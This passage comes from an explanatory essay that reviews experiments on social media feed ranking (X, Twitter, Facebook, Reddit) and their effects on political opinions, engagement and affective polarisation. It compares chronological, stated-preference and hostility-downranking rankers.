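Most people in the Facebook experiment had used the algorithm for years before the researchers switched it off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Before the study, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

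The figures below are differences in percentage points from people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
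| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. The test of switching the algorithm off had 3,759 participants and the test of switching it on had 1,206, so a small sample doesn't explain the missing effects. Affective polarisation didn't change in either test.

Gauthier and colleagues start their explanation with the accounts people follow. Political activists supplied 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological one, while the share from news organisations was 11% in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one. People who had just moved to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. If they had then gone back to chronological order, they would still have been following those accounts, and their feeds would have contained 60% more posts by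 conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study react differently to new material. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits and still found the difference, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

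If their explanation is right, the Facebook result is much less reassuring than it looked, because an algorithm's effects can persist after somebody turns it off. A legal right to a feed without profiling would also do less for long-standing users than for people opening their first account. The political direction of the effect may not hold on other platforms or at other times, since the experiment tested one platform in one summer, and the change in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents.

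### Ranking by what people say they want

Chronological order doesn't depend on which posts people value. A platform could instead ask people what they want to see and rank posts by their answers, and the European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on such stated preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied how this might affect what people see on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 users saw, in mixed order, the first ten posts that the algorithm had picked for them and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. For each post, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

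The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. Compared with the newest posts, the posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD), and left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD). People liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall (0.06 SD) but liked the political posts it chose less (0.18 SD). Earlier tests at Twitter had nevertheless found that the algorithm increased the time people spent there.

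Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from what they said they wanted to see, counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and taking the ten posts with the highest scores. This list was less angry, less partisan and happier than the algorithm's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it left out posts from the other political side, which made the feed more one-sided. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after the algorithm's list.

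A small addition to the rule largely fixed this. With only three possible scores, many posts tie, and the software had broken ties at random. If somebody answers "yes" to 14 posts and the list has room for ten, the software can instead start by leaving out posts that attack the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties this way, the list contained far less hostility and didn't favour the reader's own side more than the other two lists did. They could make this addition only because they had measured the effects of the original rule.

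Nobody used these lists as a feed, and each drew on only about twenty posts, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. A platform could choose from thousands and might find polite posts from the other side that people would welcome.

### Moving hostile posts down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed live feeds on X, whereas the study of plain-language re-ranking on YouTube used recorded sessions. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. A browser extension sent each participant's For You feed to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight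 counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension did not change the feeds for the first three days. Of the 1,256 Americans who finished, 727 were in an experiment that pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and 529 were in one that added more. Each experiment had its own control group. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by 23% in the second.

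Afterwards, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the American parties. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the increase in warmth. But chance is a less likely explanation because two separate experiments found effects of similar size in opposite directions. Three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

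The rule also affected people's moods while they scrolled. Those shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower. After the experiment, when they looked back on the week, the differences were no longer significant.

This rule may have succeeded where chronological order failed because it changed much more of what people saw. It moved almost ten hostile posts in every hundred out of sight, while chronological order on Facebook removed one or two uncivil ones. The participants also saw an unusual amount of politics, since the researchers admitted only people whose feeds had at least 5% political content.

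Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and conclude that any effect would be small, but their figures don't justify much confidence in that conclusion. With fewer hostile posts in their feeds, people reshared 0.46% of posts instead of 0.74% and liked 4.15% instead of 4.96%. Both rates rose when feeds contained more hostile posts. The study was too small to establish whether these differences were real, but if real, the drop in likes was about a sixth, which is a large loss for a company.

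### Five rules on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique for much longer and on more people. They studied 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. Their extension either applied one of five rankers to a person's feeds on all three platforms or left the platforms' own ranking in place. The organisers chose the two "bridging" rankers themselves and found the other three through a competition among researchers.

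| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Fell, but not significantly |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Fell, but not significantly |
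| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Fell, but not significantly |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

The team had the usual trouble turning words into software. The bridging rankers were also supposed to reward nuance, but the researchers removed the nuance classifier because it responded mostly to comment length. They also dropped a profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive posts. Nobody systematically checked the language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would value.

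Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with one of the rankers would be less polarised than a random person without one about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankers had no effect. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, equal to about two and a half years of the long-term increase. Stray and colleagues describe this as similar to Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, but this overstates the similarity, because Piccardi measured only warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 degrees came from people cooling towards their own.

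Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds) on X. According to the paper's subtitle, polarisation fell "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is true of X but not quite of Facebook or Reddit. The result for X suggests that a platform's existing algorithm isn't always the best one, even for keeping people there.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen something bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 SD, a larger change than in polarisation. The Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064) rankers accounted for most of the drop. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news can be depressing and that these rankers may have displaced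 posts people valued.

Add News reduced polarisation but made people's experiences worse. It also didn't increase people's knowledge of the news, which it was designed to do. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic has the best record of the five, since it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening experiences. But its effect on polarisation wasn't statistically distinguishable from that of the version that only moved good posts up.

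Well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence and beliefs about the other side's support for it did not change significantly. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers had specified ten primary outcomes in advance. If the rankers had no real effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about 40%. The fall in polarisation is more credible than that figure suggests because all five rankers lowered it and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar result.

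Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar for every ranker, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but the results may not apply to people less willing to stay in an experiment.

### Would a platform get larger effects?

Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to have a larger effect if a platform adopted them for everyone. One reason is that the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. For a participant who did only the required minimum of 30% of their browsing on a computer, covering phones too would more than triple the exposure. If the effect grew in proportion, 0.027 SD would become about 0.09, which is still small. Piccardi and colleagues had told participants to use X only in a browser, so their extension should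 have covered nearly everything people saw there, and it shifted feelings by about two degrees. However, their experiment lasted only a week and did not change other platforms.

Another reason is that people influence one another. Somebody who becomes less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, so their friends see fewer of them too. An experiment on scattered individuals misses this, because their friends still use the old ranking. D'Ignazi and colleagues found such an effect on what people read. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed for every user at once and finds a consistently less segregated debate, an effect that trials on individuals can't detect. Reposts fell by 1.5 per user on average, though engagement rose in about a third of the months. Both studies support the idea that effects spread,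 but neither measured how people feel about their opponents.

A platform could test the idea directly by giving a new ranker to whole groups of friends or whole cities and comparing them with others. Outsiders can't do this with a browser extension, and platforms have let academics run controlled experiments in only a few cases, as Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out.

The third reason is that people might change what they write. If constructive posts got more readers, politicians and journalists might write more of them, just as a Polish party wrote more negative posts after Facebook's 2018 change. But they would then be writing for the classifiers. Hardly anyone had a reason to do that during the Challenge, because only a few thousand people saw the results, so the classifiers scored posts whose authors weren't trying to fool them. If a whole platform used the ranking, a campaign team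 would soon learn that posts showing curiosity rank higher and begin phrasing its insults as questions. If the researchers had kept the classifier for nuance, people could have moved their comments up just by making them longer.
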